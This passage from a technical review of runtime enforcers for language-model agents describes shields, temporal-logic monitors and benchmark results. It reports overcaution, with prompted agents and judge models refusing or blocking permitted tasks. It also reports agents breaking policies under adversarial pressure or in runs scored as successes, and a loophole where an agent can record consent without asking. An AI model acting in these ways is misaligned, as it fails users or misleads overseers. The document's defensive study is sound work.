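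Rules can also change during a run. Corsi and colleagues study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, and each obstacle adds a safety rule. With n possible rules there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to prepare a shield for each, so they compute one shield per rule in advance and combine the relevant ones during the run. They first keep only the actions that all of these shields permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action, for example if one shield allows only turning left and another only turning right. They therefore remove such states, then the states that cannot avoid them, and so on. Combining shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

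A new rule may also arrive too late. If the shop introduces the delivery rule after the agent has made a refund without checking the mail, the run is already outside the new winning region. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everything the robot's sensors can't yet detect as an obstacle. An equally cautious shop would apply new rules only to new sessions.

### When the environment model is wrong

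The guarantee in the mail game assumes that the mail service stays up after a successful check. If the service fails between the check and the confirmation, the agent is required to send a confirmation but cannot, even though the shield permitted every step leading to this dead end.

In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the system wins if the environment contradicts the abstraction, because the shield only has to work in environments that match it. After such a contradiction, the shield guarantees nothing. It can still detect the mismatch, since the abstraction does not allow the observed reply, and an engineer can use this to stop the agent or call a person.

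A more cautious model can make the shield too restrictive. If the mail service may fail at any time, even after a successful check, "owing, mail up" is no longer safe. The winning region then contains only the idle states and the good ending, so the shield never permits a refund. An assumption between these extremes may work better. If the mail service never fails more than twice in a row, the agent can always deliver a confirmation within three attempts, and the shield can permit refunds without a check. The shop would have to find out whether its mail provider meets that standard.

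A coarse model can also make an enforcer block too much, even if the model is correct. Corsi and colleagues divide a robot's continuous surroundings into cells and assume the worst about movement within each cell. Their shields are safe for the real robot if the model covers everything the robot can do, but they are the most permissive possible only for the grid. Smaller cells make the shields less restrictive but slower to compute.

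### MENTOR: from a manual to a shield

Language-model agents mostly work from written procedures, which someone has to turn into a game. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. Its running example is a manual for business trips. An employee must check the distance before any booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if they have an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago.

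Three language-model agents translate the manual before any task begins. One writes the formulas. Another writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not, and a program compares these labels with what the formulas imply. The third settles the remaining disagreements. This process can still miss or misread a rule. For a route from x to y, the first requirement becomes

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y).

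The rule requiring a distance check before a booking has the same form as the approval rule. The system tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Montreal does not permit a booking to Chicago. Another formula requires a successful booking before the agent ends the task.

Next, a program turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its tools. Each state of the game records what the rest of the run must still satisfy, as in the automaton for the refund rules. The program then computes a *strategy template*, which labels the calls in each state instead of prescribing one. *Unsafe* calls violate a requirement at once or make a later violation unavoidable. *Progressing* calls bring an open duty closer to completion. All other calls are allowed but do not advance any open duty.

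| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Trip requested, distance unknown | book train, book flight, end task | check distance |
| Distance at least 500 km, nothing booked | end task | book flight |
| Flight booked successfully | – | end task |

In the second situation the agent may check the distance again, although this achieves nothing. Strategy templates come from the theory of two-player games, where one template represents many winning strategies. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses them to make learned policies meet obligations as well as safety properties, and tests the method on a simulated robot. The shield makes actions that lead to progress more likely, and the size of the increase is adjustable. At a low setting the robot is mostly free to pursue its reward, while at a high one it goes promptly to, say, the charging station.

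The strength of MENTOR's guarantee depends on what "safe" means. Anand and colleagues describe a call as safe if a compliant complete trace is still possible after it. This is close to the nonblocking standard, and it would count a refund before a mail check as safe. The travel example could hardly use the stricter standard, because a booking tool might always fail, and then no strategy could force a successful booking. A shop that wants the stronger protection can write "check the mail before a refund" into its manual.

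The template covers the order of tools but not the details of a call, such as the class of travel, which can take unlimited values. MENTOR handles these with Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. For the third rule the condition is

class = business → business_allowed,

where business_allowed is true only if the run so far has established both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. The user gave no urgent reason, so MENTOR blocks the business-class booking. The solver then looks for values that would satisfy the conditions and finds the same flight in economy. A separate language model, the labeler, extracts the facts that these checks need from the user's request and from tool results in ordinary language.

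### Delivering the verdict by text or by token

MENTOR has two ways to act on its verdicts. One, the *prompt shield*, works with any model. If a call is unsafe or its arguments are wrong, the shield blocks it and returns a message that quotes the rule and suggests an allowed call. If a call is allowed but duties remain open, the shield adds a reminder to the call's result. It also keeps the task from ending while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls.

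The *token shield* needs access to the model's probabilities for its next token, the small piece of text it generates at each step. It sets the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names to zero. For a token that continues a progressing call, it replaces the probability p with

p + ηb,

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The experiments used η = 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and rises with every step at which the agent does not make the progressing call.

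This addresses the stalling problem from the mail game. Suppose the agent owes a confirmation, the mail is up, and the model gives "check" a probability of 0.9 and "confirm" 0.1. If each name is a single token, the first adjustment raises "confirm" to (0.1 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.40. If the agent keeps checking and the model's own probabilities don't change, the second adjustment gives (0.1 + 1.0)/2.0 = 0.55 and the third gives 0.64. The agent can still choose either action, but endless checking becomes less and less likely. MENTOR still examines the finished call, because the token shield restricts each argument separately and can let through a forbidden combination.

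### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight benchmark domains, four from MANTRA, two from AgentOrca and two from SOP-Bench. On MANTRA they compared it with three other guards. AgentSpec enforces rules in a special-purpose language, Progent has a language model write restrictions during the run, and DynaGuard has a language model judge each call. The team generated AgentSpec's rules with MENTOR's translation process, so any difference between the two does not simply reflect better rule-writing. The table gives the percentage of single runs that succeeded on MANTRA, averaged over four open-weight models.

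| Domain | Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 47 | 56 | 65 | 58 | 36 | 76 | 69 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 43 | 51 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 72 | 70 |
| Retail | 57 | 31 | 39 | 34 | 26 | 48 | 49 |
| Airline | 44 | 45 | 51 | 46 | 36 | 65 | 63 |

MENTOR had the best average in every domain, although AgentSpec beat it in a few cases, such as with the largest of the four models on the operations tasks (84 percent against 79). The other guards often failed because they blocked a call without indicating what the agent should do next. In one flight-booking run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation. AgentSpec correctly blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs on one task, but the agent then booked nothing in 5 of those runs.

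On AgentOrca, the paper reports how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five runs. With the prompt shield, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from 0 to 76 percent on banking tasks and from 0 to 85 percent on healthcare tasks. The strongest, Qwen3.6, had less room to improve and rose from 82 to 90 percent in banking and from 87 to 92 percent in healthcare. Two small commercial models on MANTRA also improved on this measure, but sometimes only slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23 to 26 percent on the retail tasks, which is within the margin of error.

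The SOP-Bench results are hard to interpret because the benchmark's scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls. When a Qwen3 model did the patient-registration tasks without a shield, 68 percent of the runs scored as successes contained a registration that contradicted the agent's own lookups. With the prompt shield, none did. Anand and colleagues therefore report these scores separately.

The prompt shield's advice helps only if the model follows it. Llama 3.1 succeeded in all five runs on 9 percent of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks with the prompt shield and 42 percent with the token shield. In one task, the agent had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. The prompt shield blocked the attempt to give food and suggested the check, but the agent kept trying to hand over milk until the run ended. With the token shield, the agent could not write that call, so it checked the inventory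 and treated the patient.

The token shield has drawbacks too. On the retail tasks, it raised the average number of calls Qwen3 proposed from 3.7 to 12.4 per task. Engineers must also adapt it to each model's tool-call format.

Even with MENTOR, about half of the retail runs failed. The shield can block an unsafe call if the translation and the labels are correct, but it cannot make an agent finish its task. In the MANTRA tests, the shield let an agent end the task after 25 calls even if a duty was still open. MENTOR also does not control what an agent writes to people, and Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that require conversation. A refund agent that talks to customers would need additional protection.

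### Predicting danger from past runs

Shields need a model of the environment but none of the agent. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, take a different approach and learn from recorded runs how the agent and its environment usually behave together. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. A program counts how often the runs move from each state to each other state. If n_ij moves lead from state i to state j, out of n_i moves from i in total, the estimated probability is

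(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where k_i is the number of moves from i that are physically possible. The added 1 prevents the program from treating a possible move as impossible merely because it is missing from the records. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the probability of staying safe from now on, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

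Suppose that in the shop's records, the next event after a refund with unchecked mail is a delivered confirmation 90 percent of the time, a failed attempt that leaves the agent in the same state 8 percent, and an early end to the session 2 percent. The probability x of an eventual confirmation satisfies x = 0.90 + 0.08x, so x is about 0.978. With θ = 0.95, ProbGuard would allow the refund, and about one customer in 46 would never get a confirmation. With θ = 0.99, it would intervene. The shield in the mail game blocks this refund whatever the percentages are.

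Wang and Wei tested the method on household tasks with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. In one mode ProbGuard stopped the run when the risk was too high, and in the other it warned the agent and let it reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

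Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved much more of that work but allowed several times as many unsafe runs.

ProbGuard was also tested on a simulated self-driving system, in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and it gave a warning beforehand in every one. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation.

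ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee, but the experiments did not meet its requirements. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. The household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task, but Wang and Wei used 30. An error of 0.1 is also large compared with the 2 percent risk in the refund example. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant about the past. If mail failures are more common after a software update and no condition records updates, more data will not correct the estimate.

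A shield, like any sound enforcer, guarantees that the rules hold whatever the agent tries to do, as long as the environment stays within the model and the monitor reads events correctly. ProbGuard estimates what will probably happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. Those records can be misleading if the agent gets a new language model or a customer deliberately manipulates it. But the estimates are useful when a shield with an accurate environment model would forbid the task entirely. For example, if the mail service can fail at any moment, a strict shield forbids every refund, but given an estimated risk of 2 percent, the shop can decide whether to accept a few missing confirmations.

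## How are temporal rules enforced on language-model agents?

Most language-model agents receive their rules as text in the prompt, alongside the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. As a session grows, a rule given at the start makes up a smaller share of what the model reads. An enforcer keeps the rule outside the model, so the length of the session can't affect it.

### Prompted rules in long sessions

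Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well agents keep following prompted rules as a conversation goes on. In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application. At the second turn it read a file with eight rules about the format of its replies: three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At one turn between the 5th and the 25th, a scripted message asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the reply against each rule. The study ran 4,416 trials on 12 models but has results for individual rules from only four. The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed each of two rules.

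| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 33 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 27 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 60 | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Compliance with the bullet-point rule also fell when Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the prompt. At turn 5, it dropped from 73 to 50 percent for Mistral and from 60 to 10 percent for Qwen.

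The evidence is narrower than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Mistral's decline in compliance with prohibitions came from the rules against bullet points and code blocks, while its compliance with the other three stayed at 87 percent or higher. Qwen often broke the requirement to end each reply with a fixed tag. Gamage also acknowledges that a model may keep meeting a requirement because its earlier replies serve as examples, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no such examples. It is unknown whether a rule such as "no refund before approval" decays at the same rate as a formatting rule.

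*Governance Decay* (2026) is closer to the shop's situation because its rules forbid particular tool calls. When a session outgrows the space available, the surrounding software may compact it by replacing older turns with something shorter, and a rule can get lost. Across seven models, compaction mainly weakened rules specific to an organisation, such as a limit on spending without approval. It had little effect on norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not leaking secret keys. The shop's approval rule is also vulnerable, because a refund doesn't look wrong in itself.

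Newer models still make such mistakes. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product above 50 dollars, and at turn 17 the model recommended 349-dollar headphones. Gamage suggests repeating the rules every few turns, which may help, but compliance still depends on the model.

### One refund call at the tool boundary

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, an enforcer that checks each tool call just before the surrounding software executes it. Their example policy requires approval before a refund and limits the amount to 42 dollars. Suppose an agent with no approval on record proposes a refund of 50 dollars:

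1. The software parses the call and passes it to the enforcer instead of the payment system.
2. The enforcer evaluates its *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests of the call and the session so far. "This is a refund" is true, and "the amount is at most 42 dollars" is false.
3. The enforcer provisionally advances the automaton with these answers. An unapproved refund leads to the dead state.
4. The enforcer therefore blocks the call and takes back the provisional step.
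5. In place of the tool's result, the model receives an explanation, such as "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first".
6. The model chooses its next action with this message in its input.

The agent may need several attempts:

| Proposed call | State before the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| refund 50 dollars | not yet approved | blocked: no approval, and over the limit |
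| approve | not yet approved | executed, state becomes "approved" |
| refund 50 dollars | approved | blocked: over the limit |
| refund 42 dollars | approved | executed, state becomes "awaiting confirmation" |

Taking back the provisional step is essential because the automaton would otherwise stay in the dead state after the first attempt. The enforcer would then have to block every later action, even though no money had left the shop.

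The enforcer also needs the results of the calls it allows, since a request for approval that comes back "denied" must not count as an approval. ContrAgent adds each result to the record of the call that produced it, and checks the result before the model receives it. It can withhold a result that breaks a rule, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

Many recent systems are variations on this loop. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what such agents may do. MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues described above, takes its verdicts from a game solved in advance, and *AgentLTL* (2026) writes its rules directly in terms of tool names and argument types. CaMeLoT, discussed as a related system in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), checks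 an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. AgentSpec, Agent-C and ContrAgent all check actions as they come, but they differ in how developers write the rules and in what happens after a violation.

### AgentSpec: triggers, predicates and actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, build each rule from a trigger, a list of predicates and an enforcement action. The shop's refund limit could look like this:

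```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund
check over_limit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a refund, AgentSpec runs `over_limit`, a short Python function that a developer has written. If the function returns true, AgentSpec takes the enforcement action. There are four to choose from:

- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks a person whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the developer has chosen in advance.
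- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it has violated and lets it plan again.

AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

AgentSpec's language has no temporal operators. To express the approval rule, a developer has to write a predicate function, such as `no_approval_yet`, that searches the agent's history. The logic about order is then in ordinary code, and AgentSpec receives only the function's result. It therefore has no formula from which to build an automaton or detect that two rules will conflict later.

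Wang and colleagues mostly tested rules about single dangerous actions. With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot carried out none of its hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without it, the robot completed up to 79 percent of the tasks in a hazard category. AgentSpec also lowered success on safe tasks from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. It intercepted more than 90 percent of risky programs from a coding agent and kept a simulated car within the law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while whole runs took 10 to 25 seconds.

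The team wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests. The results therefore show that the mechanism is fast and reliable against hazards that somebody has foreseen, but they show little about rules on the order of actions.

### Agent-C: a solver that checks each call

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, has temporal relations built into its language. An approval rule for individual orders looks like this:

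`before(refund(order = a), True, approve(order = b), a == b)`

The agent must call *approve* for order a before it issues any refund for that order. `True` means that the rule covers every refund. Unlike the simple approval rule, this version does not let an approval for one order permit a refund for another.

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to current data in the shop's systems, which Agent-C reads through functions supplied by the tools' developers. The ban on refunds to a different payment method requires this data because the original method may not appear in the conversation. One of these functions looks up the original method and compares it with the one in the proposed call.

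To check a call, Agent-C translates the rules into a logical formula Ψ and the trace, including the proposed call, into a formula T. It then asks Z3, the solver that MENTOR also uses, whether

T ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable. If it is, some continuation of the run still complies with the rules, and Agent-C accepts the call. If it isn't, the call would cause a permanent violation. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver finds no answer within its limit of two minutes. The check does not consider whether the environment will cooperate, so Agent-C would allow a refund while the mail service is down.

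Agent-C handles rejected calls differently depending on the model. With an open-weight model, it controls the text as the model generates it. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C makes the model rewrite only that argument. The solver then checks the complete call. If the solver rejects it, Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and samples another call.

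This requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers do not reveal, so for Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. If repeated attempts fail in either case, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read at its next step.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Both achieved full compliance, but the agent completed 42 percent of the ordinary retail tasks with backtracking and 37 percent with reprompting. Backtracking also needed fewer output tokens per model call, about 360 compared with 600 for reprompting.

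### Agent-C on τ-bench

The main test used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to someone else's order. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5.

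These totals combine kinds of task with very different results. Each table cell gives the percentage without Agent-C, then with it. *Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while following the policy, and *harm* is the share of adversarial tasks in which it granted the customer something they were not allowed to have.

| Model and domain | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Conformance, adversarial tasks | Utility | Harm |
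|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 23.5 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 47.1 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 70.6 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 78.4 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |

The paper's abstract reports that pooled utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, but these figures do not follow from the per-domain results.

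Agent-C's largest effect was on the adversarial tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks, even though the policy was in its instructions. Utility improved much less than conformance. On the airline tasks, Claude's conformance rose by 30 percentage points and its utility by 1.5, so most of the runs that Agent-C kept within the rules still failed to solve the customer's problem.

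Weaker models gained more. On the ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-32B had the following results:

| Guard | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (a second model as judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. In one of its failures, AgentSpec did not stop an agent that identified a customer correctly and then tried to open somebody else's order, which illustrates the value of access to the shop's data. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C with the same model, 38.7 against 35.8 percent. Agent-C also slowed the ordinary tasks, which took an average of 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 seconds for the unprotected agent.

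### ContrAgent: assumptions and guarantees

ContrAgent's rules are *assume-guarantee contracts*, an idea from the design of engineered systems. A contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. Both are LTLf formulas. For example, a contract might assume that the approval service supplies valid information and require the agent to refund no more than the authorised amount.

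To keep the two sides apart, Xiao and colleagues divide the predicates. The agent determines which tools it calls, with what arguments and how often. The environment determines the tools' results, the user's messages and the permissions. Only predicates about the environment may appear in an assumption. At each point in the run, the contract has one of three values:

- *Idle*, if the assumption is permanently violated.
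- *Fail*, if the guarantee is permanently violated but the assumption is not.
- *Active*, in all other cases.

If the approval service returns a corrupt record and the agent then refunds the wrong amount, the recorded run gets the value "idle", so the shop's engineers know to check the service. If the record was valid and the agent ignored it, the run gets the value "fail". A monitor with only a rule about the agent would report the same violation in both cases.

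The contract is the logical formula A → G, which is true whenever A is false. On its own, it would stop constraining the agent just when the approval data became unreliable. During a live run, ContrAgent therefore also intervenes when an event violates an assumption, and it can withhold the corrupt record from the agent.

Instead of building each formula's automaton in full, the software uses progression without a satisfiability check, so it can report a permanent violation late.

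ContrAgent also checks each contract separately during a run, so it can easily report which rule the agent broke but can miss conflicts between rules. Before deployment, it tests whether all the contracts can hold together. The shop's approval, confirmation and closure rules would pass this test because many runs satisfy all three. But during a run, ContrAgent would let the agent close an account while a refund awaits confirmation.

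The three systems also handle a refund that still lacks its confirmation in different ways:

| System | Unapproved refund | Unconfirmed refund when the agent tries to finish |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a developer's function finds no approval, and the chosen action follows | a rule triggered by the finish event can send the confirmation itself |
| Agent-C | the solver rejects the call, and the model generates another | the solver finds that the run cannot end in compliance, and the run ends in an error state |
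| ContrAgent | the model receives an explanation and can retry | the model receives a reminder, and the contract fails if it does not act |

If a contract requires a particular tool call as the agent's very next action, ContrAgent requests that call at once and rejects any other.

### ContrAgent on SOPBench

SOPBench tests whether agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a hotel and a university. SOP-Bench, used in the MENTOR experiments, is a different benchmark. Some SOPBench tasks request an action that the procedure permits, and others request one that it forbids. Xiao and colleagues report *success*, the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety*, the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

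They ran 40 tasks per domain with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under four conditions:

| Condition | Success | Safety | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The rise in safety from 32 to 98 percent overstates ContrAgent's effect, because the agent in the first row had never received the procedure. Compared with an agent that had it in the prompt, ContrAgent improved safety by only four percentage points. The difference in success was larger, because prompted agents refused many requests that the procedure allowed, and the judge model blocked even more. ContrAgent added little time because it evaluates fixed predicates without a second model.

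Its remaining failures had other causes. In healthcare, success fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent did not try again after receiving the explanation for a blocked call. At the university, safety was 83 percent because the agent made a permitted change that the benchmark's scoring could not distinguish from the forbidden one.

The number of rules strongly affected the comparison:

| Condition | Success, 1–2 rules | Success, 10 or more | Safety, 1–2 rules | Safety, 10 or more |
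|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 93% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 87% | 18% | 100% | 84% |
| Second model judges each call | 68% | 6% | 100% | 96% |
| ContrAgent | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one or two rules, the prompted agent completed more of the permitted tasks than ContrAgent and was equally safe. With ten or more, the prompted agent refused most permitted tasks. A prompt may therefore be enough for ordinary requests under a very short procedure, although Agent-C's adversarial tests show that prompting can fail badly when a customer pressures the agent.

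ContrAgent's safety also depends less on the quality of the model than the prompted agent's does. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94 to 45 percent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 percent. ContrAgent's success rate dropped from 90 to 68 percent, because the weaker agent was worse at completing tasks.

Xiao and Liu have a commercial interest in these results because they work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source enforcement software was the starting point for ContrAgent. Ugare, one of Agent-C's developers, also works at Meta, but none of the models in that test came from Meta.

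Models stronger than those in both studies have since appeared. They may break rules less often and so benefit less from enforcement, at least on ordinary tasks. In a sample of recorded SOPBench runs without enforcement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 417 unsafe traces and the newer GPT-5 produced 14.

### Auditing runs that scored as successes

Contracts can also check recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues used them to check recordings of attacks and other unsafe behaviour, and 4,464 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. The benchmark scores a run by the final state of the database, so an agent can get full marks even if it broke the procedure. The audit applied 37 rules from the benchmark's policies that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls.

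Each model attempted every task four times. In the table, the figure before the arrow is the percentage of tasks with the correct outcome in all four attempts. The figure after the arrow is the percentage with the correct outcome and no broken rules in all four attempts.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 → 0 | 36.0 → 0 | 25.4 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7, without one formatting rule | 59.6 → 59 | 36.0 → 26 | 25.4 → 19 |
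| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 → 46.5 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 19.3 → 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 | 17.5 → 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 → 41.2 | 38.0 → 30.0 | 26.3 → 12.3 |

Claude's zeros come almost entirely from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs. Excluding this rule nearly closes the gap in retail, but about a quarter of the consistently successful tasks in the other two domains still involve a violation.

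A message sent in the same turn as a tool call rarely harms a customer, so the zeros are weak evidence of how dangerous Claude 3.7 was. Other violations matter more. In telecom, for example, 46 percent of o4-mini's successful runs broke a rule by acting before looking up the customer's data usage. An audit that counts every violation equally does not separate minor violations from serious ones, so its users should look at the results for each rule.

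### What 100 percent conformance means

Kamath and colleagues' proof implies that any model will conform fully to the specification Ψ, so a lower score would have pointed to a fault in the software. But Ψ contains only the rules someone has encoded. If the shop's policy also requires a manager's approval for refunds on opened goods and nobody encodes this, an agent can ignore that requirement in every run and still score 100 percent.

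The harm scores are better evidence that the rules covered what mattered, because the team listed the malicious actions for each adversarial task by hand. With Agent-C, no agent completed any of those actions, although there were only 34 adversarial tasks.

To measure how many unsafe runs a set of rules can miss, Xiao and colleagues applied their SOPBench contracts to 5,435 recorded runs that the benchmark counts as unsafe. The contracts caught about 75 percent. Correcting any errors in the most influential predicate raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining quarter to missing rules. The contracts caught only 55 percent of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how this fits with the 98 percent safety rate in that test.

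Even an encoded rule may check less than the policy requires. The τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent before certain changes, but customers give consent in ordinary conversation, which Agent-C doesn't interpret. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. An agent can satisfy the rule by calling this tool without asking the customer.

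## How well do agents work when a process model steers them?

Agent-C and ContrAgent stop an agent from making a forbidden call, but the agent still has to find its own way through the task. A process model can also settle what comes next. Developers have connected such models to language-model agents in three ways:

- A workflow engine runs the process and calls the language model only inside certain steps.
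- The language model runs the process, following a written procedure in its prompt.
- The language model chooses its own actions, while a separate verifier tracks its place in a workflow graph and advises it.

In the shop, an engine would move each case from *identify* to *approve* to *refund*, and call a model only to read the customer's message or write the confirmation. A model with a written procedure would have to keep track of the completed steps itself, though a verifier could remind it if it lost its place.

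### A workflow engine that calls the model

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write the procedure as an ordinary program, which they call a blueprint. One of their examples diagnoses a Java server that has run out of memory. The program, rather than the model, reads the memory statistics and chooses a branch by comparing one figure with a threshold of 0.9. The model then interprets the data on that branch, and the program checks the format of its answer before continuing.

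They tested the approach on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips of three to seven days. A plan has to meet "hard" constraints, which are the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and "commonsense" constraints, such as ending in the home city and never repeating a restaurant. To prevent repeats, the blueprint keeps a list of the restaurants already used and removes them from the options before the model picks one. The comparison included ReAct, a standard loop in which the model chooses every action, and ATLAS, a team of cooperating model agents. All the systems used Claude Sonnet 4.

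| System | Plans meeting all commonsense constraints | Plans meeting all hard constraints | Plans meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16.50% | 39.10% | 10.40% |
| ATLAS | 31.00% | 42.00% | 18.00% |
| Blueprint | 54.44% | 38.89% | 35.56% |

The blueprint nearly doubled ATLAS's final pass rate by doing better on the commonsense constraints. It did slightly worse on the hard constraints, for which it provides less structure.

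The paper also reports 11 commonsense violations for the blueprint and 275 for ATLAS, and 336 hard-constraint violations for the blueprint and 265 for ATLAS. The commonsense counts do not fit the pass rates, because if 54.44 percent of the blueprint's 1,000 plans met every commonsense constraint, the other 455 or so must each contain at least one violation. The blueprint's percentages are also odd for a test of 1,000 trips, since they exactly match 64, 98 and 70 plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set. ATLAS's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 180, so the two systems may have planned different trips, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.

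A blueprint might score higher only because its author knows the benchmark's rules. To test this, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for constraint satisfaction, ATLAS scored 24.50 and the blueprint scored 37.20. This supports the view that a program enforces a rule more reliably than a model that has the rule in its prompt. However, the scores are hard to interpret because the two rates that make them up averaged about 71 for the blueprint in the main test, far above 37.20.

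The team, which works at Alibaba, also uses blueprints to diagnose faults in production. Copying a Java server's memory pauses the server, so the program blocks the copy until the server has stopped receiving customers' requests. Engineers counted about six copies from live servers each quarter before this check and none afterwards. This is a company's before-and-after count, not a controlled experiment. The check has the same form as the approval rule and would work equally well in an enforcer without a blueprint.

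### Fixing the order of work and nothing else

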